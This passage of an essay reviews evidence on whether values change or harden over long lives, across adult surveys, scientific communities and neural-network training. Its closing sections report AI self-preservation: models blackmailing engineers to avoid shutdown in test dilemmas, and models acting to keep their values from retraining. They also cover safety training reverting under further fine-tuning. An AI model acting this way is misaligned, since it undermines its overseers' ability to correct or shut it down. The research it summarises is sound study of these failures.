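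Noise makes this test harder to interpret. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.60 and 0.54, every real change lasts, but the second answer would still get only about 61% of the weight in predicting the third, close to the 50% that a fixed baseline implies. Weak signs of updating could therefore come from either noisy questions or settled attitudes.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a method that fits all three answers at once and allows for measurement error. Applying it to the same questions in each of three panels gave 536 sets of data. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars and kept a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful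 check on the method, since someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later.

These results don't show that adults' attitudes are fixed for life. Each person was in the study for only about four years, and Vaisey and Kiley note that lasting changes could be too rare to detect. If 1% of people permanently changed their view on some question each year, only about 4% would do so during the study, but 45% would over sixty years.

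Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels from five countries, including some in which the same questions were repeated for decades. He modelled each person as having a baseline and answers that could move slowly along a straight line. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 measures, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. But the movement was small, at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. For height, a change of that size would be about half a centimetre.

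Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides mostly disagree about how to describe similar findings. One side counts the questions that show any lasting change, and the other points to how small the changes are. Across 609 measures from seven panels, they found that lasting change during the study accounted for a median of 9% of the variation left after removing noise and passing moods. Stable differences between people accounted for the rest. Those differences don't necessarily date from childhood, because a sixty-year-old joins a panel with forty years of adult change already in her baseline.

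Edelmann and colleagues also found that, on more than 80% of questions, lasting change made up a smaller share of the variation among American college graduates than among nongraduates. They suggest that college fixes people's outlooks rather than keeping them open. Graduates might also have already heard more of the arguments, in which case some of their steadiness would be warranted stability.

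Small changes in attitude can add up when many people change in the same direction. *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) used surveys of 46,510 Americans between 1972 and 2004 to track how the views of people born in the same years changed as they aged. More of the changes were towards liberal views than towards conservative ones. Danigelis told Live Science that the evidence refuted the idea that people become more conservative or more rigid as they age (*Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*). The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reported that older Americans, like younger ones, had become more conservative about premarital sex and divorce, and that many older people had started from far more conservative positions.

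The surveys interviewed different people each time, so they can't show how any one person changed. If the conservative members of a generation died sooner, for example, the generation would look more liberal in later surveys even if nobody had changed their mind. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that older people keep the views of their youth while society changes.

### Panels that measure values

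Studies of values bear more directly on drift and ossification because they ask people how important various ideals are to them. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed ratings collected between 2008 and 2019 from 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. They scored each ideal relative to the person's average rating, because rating everything as important doesn't show which ones someone would put first when ideals conflict.

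People's values kept changing at every age. Universalism, which includes caring about equality and world peace, became more important by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or 0.2 a decade, in both younger and older adults. That is about three times the average Lersch found across all his measures. Excitement and achievement lost importance among younger adults, but this decline had stopped among older adults. Kindness and conformity became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones.

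Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that about half of the variation in their data on values was within individuals rather than between them, but much of that may reflect moods and careless ratings. Differences in how individuals' values trended over time explained only about 1–2% of the total variation. As with attitudes, people's answers fluctuate a lot while their underlying values change slowly.

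German evidence also suggests that values keep changing after youth. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed a group of peace activists for 18 years and a sample of the general population for 26. Values changed until about age forty, though more slowly than earlier in life. People came to care more about helping others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. Most participants were still in their forties when the studies ended, so the studies provide little evidence about old age.

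None of these studies fully separates the effects of age from those of history. Leijen and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, found broadly similar patterns in the same Dutch panel, but they attributed differences between old and young people mainly to when they were born, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu attributed them mainly to age. A person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so statistics alone can't settle which explanation is right. The rise in universalism at every age might also reflect something happening in the Netherlands at the time.

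Broad categories can also hide changes in values. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues) compared 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Older people valued respect more than younger people did, but valued behaving properly less. Psychologists count both as conformity, so the differences partly cancel out. If one person changed the same way as she aged, she could report the same commitment to conformity for fifty years while what she meant by it changed.

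### Age, surroundings and much longer lives

The evidence is fairly consistent that people's attitudes change more easily in early adulthood than in middle age. The evidence that age itself keeps making people more resistant to change after that is much weaker. In Visser and Krosnick's surveys, the oldest people were easier to persuade than the middle-aged, which is not what we would expect if every additional year of experience made people more resistant. Declining memory and reasoning may explain this, so it doesn't show that a healthy mind would become more open again.

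A person's circumstances also seem to affect how stable their values are. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies in which people's value ratings correlated at about 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. The longer studies followed people through upheavals such as migration or having children. If the six-week correlation is below 1 only because of measurement noise, people's actual values correlated at about 0.75 over the longer period. This estimate is rough because it combines different studies, but it suggests considerable change in a short time. Most adults go through few such upheavals in any given year, which could make their values look more stable than they are.

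People gain experience, their brains age and their roles change over the same decades, so it's difficult to say which of these would affect a reasoner that never grew old. If settled roles are an important cause of rigidity, an emulated mind that held the same post for a thousand years might stay as rigid as a middle-aged person, and moving it between roles might help. But if the cause is accumulated experience, with each new piece of evidence carrying less weight, a new role would help less. Studies of whether older scientists resist new theories have the same problem, because senior scientists are usually also more experienced.

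Slow change also matters much more over longer periods. Suppose that a person's values typically move by Lersch's 0.07 standard deviations each decade. If they move in the same direction every decade, they will have moved seven standard deviations after a thousand years, which is far outside the range of ordinary human opinion. If the direction is random each time, the typical distance will be only 0.7 standard deviations. If they always return to a fixed baseline, the distance will not grow.

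Over 36 years, the longest period in Lersch's data, the corresponding distances are about 0.25, 0.13 and zero. The noise in a single survey answer is typically around half a standard deviation, so it would be hard to tell which path any one person was on. Lersch's straight lines fit much of the data well, but nobody's answers can keep moving in a straight line forever on a scale from one to seven.

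## Whether science changes by persuasion or by replacement

A community can change its views through cohort replacement even if none of its members change theirs. The physicist Max Planck believed that science mostly changes this way. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and their successors have known it from the start, not because the opponents are persuaded. Sociologists call this *Planck's principle*, and the popular version is that science advances one funeral at a time.

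The principle combines the claims that older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones do and that a theory wins mainly because the people who resist it die. If older scientists merely convert a few years late, the first claim is true, but the theory can win without anyone dying.

Science is a convenient place to test this because scientists' dated papers show when they changed their minds. Most of the evidence concerns beliefs and working habits. But scientists also disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a good explanation, and their views on these questions are closer to values.

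### When scientists convert

Planck's own experience fits his principle poorly. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on heat. Peter Messeri, who studied how geologists came to accept plate tectonics, pointed out in 1988 that Planck's thesis was generally accepted within about ten years of his first failed attempts to get recognition. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the leading opponents, was five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win people over, was fourteen years older.

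If careers last forty years and scientists' ages are evenly spread, only a quarter of them leave their field in a decade. So when a theory goes from rejection to general acceptance in that time, many scientists already in the field must have changed their minds, unless the field grew very quickly. Messeri concluded from the historical record that scientists usually adopt even revolutionary ideas in less time than it takes one generation to replace another.

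Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) studied how British scientists responded to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. Those who still rejected evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among those who had accepted it by then, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so.

Diamond (1980) ran a similar test on cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history, and found that age was only a weak factor in whether scholars accepted it.

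In geology, scientists with longer careers were at first quicker to accept that continents move, the reverse of what Planck would have predicted. Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year each began to work on that assumption. Those who had done so by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who switched in 1964, the gap was 23 years. New evidence from the sea floor and from earthquakes turned opinion in favour of the theory in 1966 and 1967. The gap narrowed, and eventually the younger scientists were converting faster.

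Messeri's explanation is risk. While most geologists considered moving continents a heresy, a young researcher who endorsed the idea could lose a career over it, but a senior one with a secure post could safely be wrong. Once the idea was respectable, this risk disappeared and younger researchers accepted it faster. Chemistry followed a similar pattern. The earliest French converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men who knew him well, and younger chemists took the lead only after 1785.

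Those large gaps are based on only a few early adopters in geology. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about conversion dates, because a young geologist who found the theory convincing in 1963 but kept quiet until it was safe would look closed-minded in these data.

These studies are also biased towards finding persuasion, because each examines a theory that was eventually accepted. If established scientists ever suppressed a good theory completely, there would be no list of its converts to analyse.

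### When a leading scientist dies

A more direct test of Planck's principle is to look at what happens after eminent scientists die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) started from 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61.

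Azoulay and colleagues took each paper a star had led in the last five years of life and used an algorithm that compares words and subject headings to find other papers on the same topic. This gave them 3,076 small subfields. To estimate what would have happened had the stars lived, they compared these with 31,142 subfields built around papers by stars who were still alive. The paired papers came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the stars were of similar age.

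After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more, the same figure in both the working paper and the published article. Within five years, this gain made up for the loss.

The extra work was influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most-cited 1% in their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

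The death of a powerful scientist does seem to let new ideas in, which supports part of what Planck said. But Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers did not overthrow the older work, since later researchers mostly kept citing it. The newcomers' total output did not rise either, because they wrote fewer papers in the fields they had come from.

### Closed minds and closed fields

The study does not measure whether the star scientists were stubborn. Their fields may have been closed for reasons that had little to do with what the stars themselves would accept.

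Few of the stars were in a position to keep outsiders out by refusing them money or space in journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Non-collaborators' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of stars with above-average citations, and by a statistically uncertain 4% after the deaths of the others.

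A star's collaborators could also keep a field closed to outsiders. In the fields of the most eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14% where few of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but did not rise where more of them had. Growth was also weaker in subfields where researchers worked on similar problems or published with one another, though these differences were not statistically significant. These comparisons are all correlations, because closed fields may differ from open ones in other ways.

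A younger researcher might therefore avoid a famous professor's subject even if the professor would have welcomed the challenge and perhaps conceded the point. In that case the field has ossified, although everyone in it still responds to reasons. A field can also change when one of its members won't. The chemist Joseph Priestley rejected the oxygen theory for the rest of his life, while other chemists came to accept it.

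The stars' ages also count against an explanation based purely on ageing minds. Most of the effect came from stars who died younger, and the effect for older stars was small and uncertain. If scientists became steadily more rigid with age, the deaths of the oldest should have had the largest effect. Older stars might already have lost influence over their fields, but that explanation also depends on influence rather than openness.

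It is harder to say whether stars stay in charge for too long. Azoulay and colleagues wrote in the summary of their working paper that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published article they are more cautious, noting that gatekeeping may help a young field build shared methods and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

### What older scientists cite

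Most scientists are not stars, and few die in mid-career. *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses citations to study the rest. Its main sample is 12.5 million scientists who published at least three papers each between 1960 and 2020 (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). With each year of a career, the average age of the work a scientist cites rises by about one month.

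*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an early version of the study by Cui, Wu and Evans, found that scientists at the start of their careers cited work that was eight years old on average, and that after forty years they cited work that was twelve years old.

Cui and colleagues call this a nostalgia effect, but it is mild. A scientist who stopped reading on her first day at work would see her references age by twelve months every year. If they age by one month, she is keeping up with eleven-twelfths of her field's movement. After forty years, the average paper she cites came out about 28 years into her career, long after her training ended. James Evans, one of the researchers, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas", which is a much stronger claim than these numbers support. If the same rate continued for a thousand years, the scientist would be citing work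 about ninety years old on average. That would be a serious handicap in a fast-moving field, but she would still be taking up newer work.

However, averages can hide what stays fixed. Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often over a career typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first publication. This resembles Hanson's picture of old software, whose content keeps changing while its underlying architecture stays the same.

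Older scientists also criticise more. In the early version of Cui and colleagues' study, the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over thirty years of a career, and the criticism fell disproportionately on younger authors. That version counted any citation that compared or contrasted two pieces of work as critical. For the later version, they had people label 20,000 passages by hand for real disagreement, and senior scientists who checked a sample judged 89% of the labels correct. Experienced scientists may criticise more because they are better at finding mistakes, so the criticism doesn't show that they resist reasons.

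Citations are also an imperfect guide to what scientists think. Cui and colleagues compared early drafts with the published versions and found signs that older reviewers push authors towards citing older work. The older citations in a young scientist's paper may therefore partly reflect the reviewers' preferences. In the early version of the study, fields with more senior scientists also took up new topics more slowly. The ageing tended to come before the slowdown, which suggests that ageing may contribute to it, but the researchers say they cannot identify the cause.

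### Disruption and what it measures

In the most widely reported result, Cui and colleagues found that as scientists age, their papers become more *novel* and less *disruptive*. A paper is novel if it connects areas of research that nobody had connected before, and disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. If this is right, experience makes people better at combining ideas and worse at replacing them.

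The usual measure of disruption is simple. Take all the later papers that cite a particular paper or anything in its list of references. Let *a* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A paper would score 1 if it completely replaced its predecessors, and −1 or somewhat higher if people only cited it alongside them.

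Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that scientists leave out references for many reasons. A paper cited only three times, twice without its references, gets a positive score of 0.33, though nobody would call it revolutionary. Using Cui and colleagues' own data for 2010, they found that the countries with the highest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq, at 57.5%, and Nigeria, at 56%. China's share was 26.9%, though its scientists had been publishing for about as long on average as those in Iraq and Nigeria. The index was probably picking up something other than breakthroughs, such as authors replacing international references with local ones.

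The objection is strongest against comparisons between countries. The finding about age comes partly from following 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least forty years, so national differences in citation habits are less likely to explain it. Following the same people also helps account for the fact that scientists who stay in research are not typical of those who started. In SciTechDaily, the economist Gerald Marschke described older scientists as people who have stood the test of time but are no longer at their best on average. A simple comparison of young and old scientists would therefore tend to understate how much individuals decline.

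The decline may still not mean that science has become less able to overturn ideas. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, split disruptive citations into types. About 74% of them came from papers that cited neither the disruptive work's references nor any other paper that cites it. Researchers often cite tools this way. A biologist who uses ImageJ, a program for analysing scientific images, cites it without discussing earlier programs or anyone else who used it. ImageJ therefore scores as highly disruptive, even though it didn't refute anyone's ideas.

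Fang and Evans built a separate index for papers that became the foundation of a new line of research, and it identified Nobel Prize-winning work better than the disruption index did. Scientists scored slightly higher on this index as they got older, but the share of citations from people who used their work on its own, often in a distant field, fell sharply with age. Evans also worked on the original study with Cui, and so had no obvious motive to undermine its finding. The claim that older scientists lose the capacity to break with the past therefore looks fairly weak.

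### Scientists who keep changing fields

In *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), Lin, Risha and colleagues examined whether the decline is the same for everyone by measuring how readily scientists enter new fields. The number of fields a scientist has published in tends to grow roughly as N^β, where N is their number of papers and β is higher for people who keep moving into new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers increased his number of fields by about 65%. For a specialised physicist with a β of 0.23, the increase was about 17%.

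Lin and colleagues then followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. The chance of writing one of the most disruptive 5% of papers fell with age in every group, but at different rates, and the quarter of scientists with the highest β stayed ahead throughout. Late in their careers, they were about as disruptive as the most specialised quarter had been at the start. They were also more likely to rely on references they had recently found, and less likely to keep citing the work they trained on.

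This may be because entering a new field makes a person a beginner again. In terms of the averaging man, someone who changes subjects has few earlier observations in the new one, so each new observation gets a large weight. This would be encouraging for a long-lived reasoner, which could change subjects many more times than a human scientist.

But Lin and colleagues did not assign anyone to change fields. The movers were more disruptive from the beginning, so they may be people who get bored easily and dislike received opinion. They also wrote more papers alone, and Fang and Evans found that teams of one or two are especially good at producing portable work, which scores high on the disruption index. Part of the movers' advantage could therefore be an artifact of the index. Cui and colleagues' early study offers some support from a different measure, since scientists who took up new topics,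 moved to new institutions or worked with younger co-authors cited newer work than those who did not.

The movers, however, published fewer papers a year than specialists throughout their careers, and their share of new scientists has fallen over the past century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. Scientists tend to resemble their supervisors in how much they move, so a community that rewards output may gradually stop training the people whose thinking stays fresh.

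### If nobody leaves

Planck's principle would be a much bigger problem for a community whose members did not die. In a simple model, a community has a fixed size, and a randomly chosen fortieth of its members are replaced each year. Newcomers adopt whatever view the current evidence supports and never change their minds. The community still learns through this turnover, even though no member learns anything after joining. Its average view moves like the estimate of a Kalman filter with a steady gain of 2.5%, because 2.5% of the members' views are new each year.

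If the members stop dying and the community stays the same size, there is no room for newcomers and its average view never changes. If it instead admits a fixed number of people each year, each year's newcomers change the average less. A community of 1,000 that admits 25 people a year and loses nobody will have 26,000 members after a thousand years, and the latest 25 will be only about a tenth of 1% of them. The averaging man has the same problem with observations. To keep each year's newcomers at 2.5% of the total for a thousand years, the community would have to become about a hundred billion times larger.

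Real people sometimes change their minds, so how much a community loses depends on how often they do. Suppose the original members all start with an old view, each has some chance every year of being persuaded of a new one, and all newcomers already hold the new view.

| Chance of persuading each member in a year | Years until half hold the new view, if 2.5% of members leave each year | The same if nobody leaves |
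|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 693 |
| 0% | 27 | Never |

In the top row, death hardly matters. Evolution and plate tectonics seem to belong there or higher, since most scientists in each field accepted the theory within about a decade. A community of immortal geologists would probably have accepted plate tectonics almost as quickly as the mortal ones did.

Values may belong further down the table. The surveys of ordinary adults found that most people's underlying attitudes change slowly, and nothing in ethics has had the effect that the sea-floor evidence had on geologists. In the bottom two rows, half the members of a mortal community hold the new view within a generation, so the community looks healthy. An observer could easily credit good arguments for change that came largely from replacement, and the mistake would become visible only once people stopped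 dying.

The table also rests on the assumption that everyone is equally easy to persuade, but Hull, Tessner and Diamond's holdouts suggest that some people are harder to persuade than others. If a tenth of a community will never change its mind, death eventually removes that tenth, while an immortal community keeps it forever. This may not matter much if others can ignore the holdouts, as they could Priestley, but it matters a great deal if the holdouts are like Azoulay and colleagues' stars, whose presence kept newcomers away.

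The closest thing to an experiment is a change in American law that ended universities' power to make professors retire at seventy in 1994. Cui and colleagues report that after the change, scientists in the United States shifted towards citing older work, compared with scientists in Britain. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was only about 0.3 years and statistically significant in just two of the years studied. References had also been getting older in both countries since long before 1994. In a second database, the average reference between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 in British ones. Letting people stay a few years longer seems to have done little measurable harm, but we can infer little from this about letting them stay for centuries.

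Established scientists can also lose their influence without leaving the field. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 machine-learning researchers who had published at the field's top conferences in the decade before deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) took over. The turning point came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet did far better than expected on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Researchers who had been successful before then, or who worked in established teams, were slower to change direction.

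Bao and colleagues scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before 2013, this score had no clear relationship with citations. Afterwards, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation ranking about two percentile points lower and about 0.3 more papers a year. These correlations are modest and may partly reflect other differences between researchers, but they suggest that a field can move on from its established members' work while they are all still active.

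This happened in a field where anyone could see which method made fewer mistakes. Without a similar public test for values, newcomers to an immortal community would find it harder to show that the incumbents were wrong. The incumbents would also sometimes be right to hold out. Replacement brings in whatever views the newcomers grew up with, whether or not they are better, so a community that depends on it can drift without anyone being persuaded. If members stopped dying, the community would lose both that source of drift and the correction Planck was counting on.

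## What training fixes and what it leaves changeable in AI models

When developers of large AI models have a lot of new data, they usually train a new network from scratch on all their data, because continuing to train the old one often works badly. This is a kind of cohort replacement, and for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars. A long-lived AI reasoner might have to keep learning without a successor, so it matters why continued training often fails.

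A model's ability to keep learning is separate from how stable its values are. A model that learns new facts easily might keep the same values through a great deal of further training, or lose them after a few hundred examples.

### How a network stops learning

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output and calculates the gradient, which describes how small changes to each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process, often millions of times. *Plasticity* is the network's ability to keep learning new things in this way. A network can lose plasticity and still remember everything it learned earlier.

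Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave image-recognition networks a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on the early tasks. By the two-thousandth task, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, or worse. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones, so the networks had become worse at learning.

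The same thing can happen when the network's environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated ant-like robot walk. Its performance improved for about three million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the network failed at every attempt.

One cause of plasticity loss is that units stop responding. In many networks, a unit outputs zero unless its combined input is high enough. If a unit outputs zero for every input, a small change to its weights doesn't affect the error, so training doesn't change them and the unit keeps outputting zero. *SingularClip* (2026) describes these *dormant* units as one of several mechanisms. Another is that popular training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, which can point the wrong way when the task changes.

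Growing weights also slow learning. Many modern networks rescale their internal signals, so making all the weights in a layer ten times larger would leave its output unchanged. The weights are like an arrow whose direction affects the output but whose length does not, so training can improve the network only by turning the arrow. Each training step pushes the tip sideways, which turns the arrow but also makes it slightly longer. Suppose the arrow starts ten units long and each push is one unit. The first push turns it by about 5.7 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, each push adds one to the square of its length, so after 9,900 pushes it is 100 units long, and the next push turns it by only about 0.57 degrees.

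The man who averaged his evidence about charity also changed his view less with each new observation, but with good reason, because he had learned more. The arrow gets longer even if the pushes are pure noise, so it can become harder to turn without any learning.

A network can also rely too heavily on its early data, which researchers call *primacy bias*. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) treat it as one of several earlier descriptions of plasticity loss. They found that game-playing networks lose their ability to learn good strategies as they cycle through a series of Atari games. Early experience has extra influence in reinforcement learning because the network's own behaviour determines what it sees next. For example, a network that learns early to hide in a corner will mostly see corners afterwards. Similarly, the first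 few draws from Pólya's urn largely determine the final share of each colour.

In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues look at the state of a network when a new task begins. If you picture error as height in a landscape, a healthy network starts on ground that curves in many directions. They found that most of this curvature disappears before a network fails to learn, and following the slope downhill no longer works well.

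Dohare and colleagues found remedies. Penalising large weights often helped, and one network trained with this penalty was still improving after 5,000 tasks. Their best method, continual backpropagation, also resets a tiny proportion of little-used units to random starting values at each step. This resembles cohort replacement within a single network. The reset units can learn because they retain nothing from earlier training, while the heavily used units stay in place.

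### Plasticity in language models

Those experiments used fairly small networks, and none involved language. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English, then on the same amount of each of seven other languages, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, to see how quickly it learned, and then discarded the copy.

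At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the starting points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks a model can read before the decline becomes measurable.

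| Parameters | Predicted tokens before the decline | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 billion | 4,000 |
| 100 million | 270 billion | 2,700 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 100 billion | 81 trillion | 810 |

Doubling a model's size delays the decline by only about 77%, so larger models last longer but can learn less per parameter. The third row fits an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that models with a billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after about two trillion tokens. The last row is much more speculative because its model is over 300 times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested. If it were right, a model that size learning from a billion tokens a day would start to lose plasticity after about 220 years.

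The decline in plasticity was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. It also appeared in three models that read all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of subject aren't the only cause. The researchers could not trace the decline to a single cause. In one model, over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, gained no more dormant units after the fifth cycle. Another model's weights shrank for twelve cycles while its learning got worse. Outdated running averages can't explain the decline either, because the researchers reset them before each language.

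These results are about learning in general and don't show that values harden. A language model can also respond to an argument in a conversation without any change to its weights, which developers normally freeze before release. But a reasoner that deliberates for centuries would need a way to retain its conclusions. If it stored them in its weights and had lost its plasticity, it might accept the same good argument for changing its values each time the argument came up, but never retain the change.

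### When a model acquires its views

Developers train a language model in several stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In *preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of answers to give more of the kind that people, or another model, preferred.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when models acquire their views during the last two stages of training. They trained four models with between three and eight billion parameters, pausing at intervals to ask them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting a position, opposing it or neutral.

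Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned one model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was already close to its peak after 9% of the fine-tuning. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral. They also fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples in which 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Neutrality hardly rose, and support for immigration went up by 15 points. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in views was a side effect.

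Preference optimisation with two popular datasets usually changed the models' views much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it, because one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They think most changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers differed more in style than in views. When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, a method called DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. If the preferred answers went against the model's existing leaning, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards them.

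Another method, PPO, hardly changed the model's views even with the new pairs. PPO looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × distance from the fine-tuned model

The second term pulls the model toward whatever fine-tuning produced, just as the woman in the random-walk model is pulled toward a centre. A large β keeps the model close to the views it picked up from its examples, even if those examples were poor. With a smaller β, the model moved further.

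Early training seems to settle many of a model's views, but this isn't good evidence that the views have hardened. The later data mostly didn't push the models to change, and PPO penalised them for changing. The surveys of human attitudes had the same problem. Bhatia and colleagues also use "values" to mean stances on public issues, which are closer to the attitudes in opinion surveys. However, they cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

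### Reverting towards pretraining

A model's views can look much less secure when later training does push against them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic: after further training, they tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. (*Alignment* here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by being helpful and refusing dangerous requests.)

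Their argument comes from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, so they treat training as squeezing several datasets into a limited space. They then prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when a small amount of new data arrives, the damage to the model's fit with each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same amount for every dataset

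If a model saw a thousand times as much text in pretraining as in alignment training, new data will damage its alignment about a thousand times as much as its pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring far more than the stiff one.

To test this, they saved copies of several models at different points in fine-tuning. They then trained each later copy on text from an earlier one, and each earlier copy on text from a later one. Training on the earlier copy's text gave lower errors in every comparison, which they take as evidence that it is easier to undo alignment than to add it. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The comparison is also indirect, because the two directions used different texts and one may have been easier to predict.

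In another experiment, the researchers trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe answers behaved better at first, but they got worse faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining, although the largest model in that comparison had only seven billion parameters.

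*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains this by a force that pulls a model back toward its pretrained state and grows stronger as alignment training stretches the model further from it. That would explain why the heavily trained models fell faster, but not why they ended up below the others, since a spring should return to the same resting point however far it was stretched.

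If the basic finding holds for larger models, good behaviour is a poor guide to how secure a model's values are. A developer who looked only at test scores would have picked the models that lost their safety training fastest. In terms of the random walk, a pull does limit how far the model's values drift, but it draws them towards the pretraining text rather than the values its developers chose.

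This elasticity is a mechanical result of training and involves no intention to resist, though some models have also acted to keep their values from being retrained.

### Values that apply only in familiar situations

Training can also produce values that work in some situations but are missing in others. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later work on this problem. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases on one test, but a shorter account of the same research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

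According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a newsletter report by DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic traced the bad behaviour to the pretrained model rather than to faulty rewards in later training. The usual alignment training consisted of chats and didn't cover situations where a model uses tools and acts on its own. The models had therefore never learned to apply good values in those situations, so their bad behaviour there wasn't value drift.

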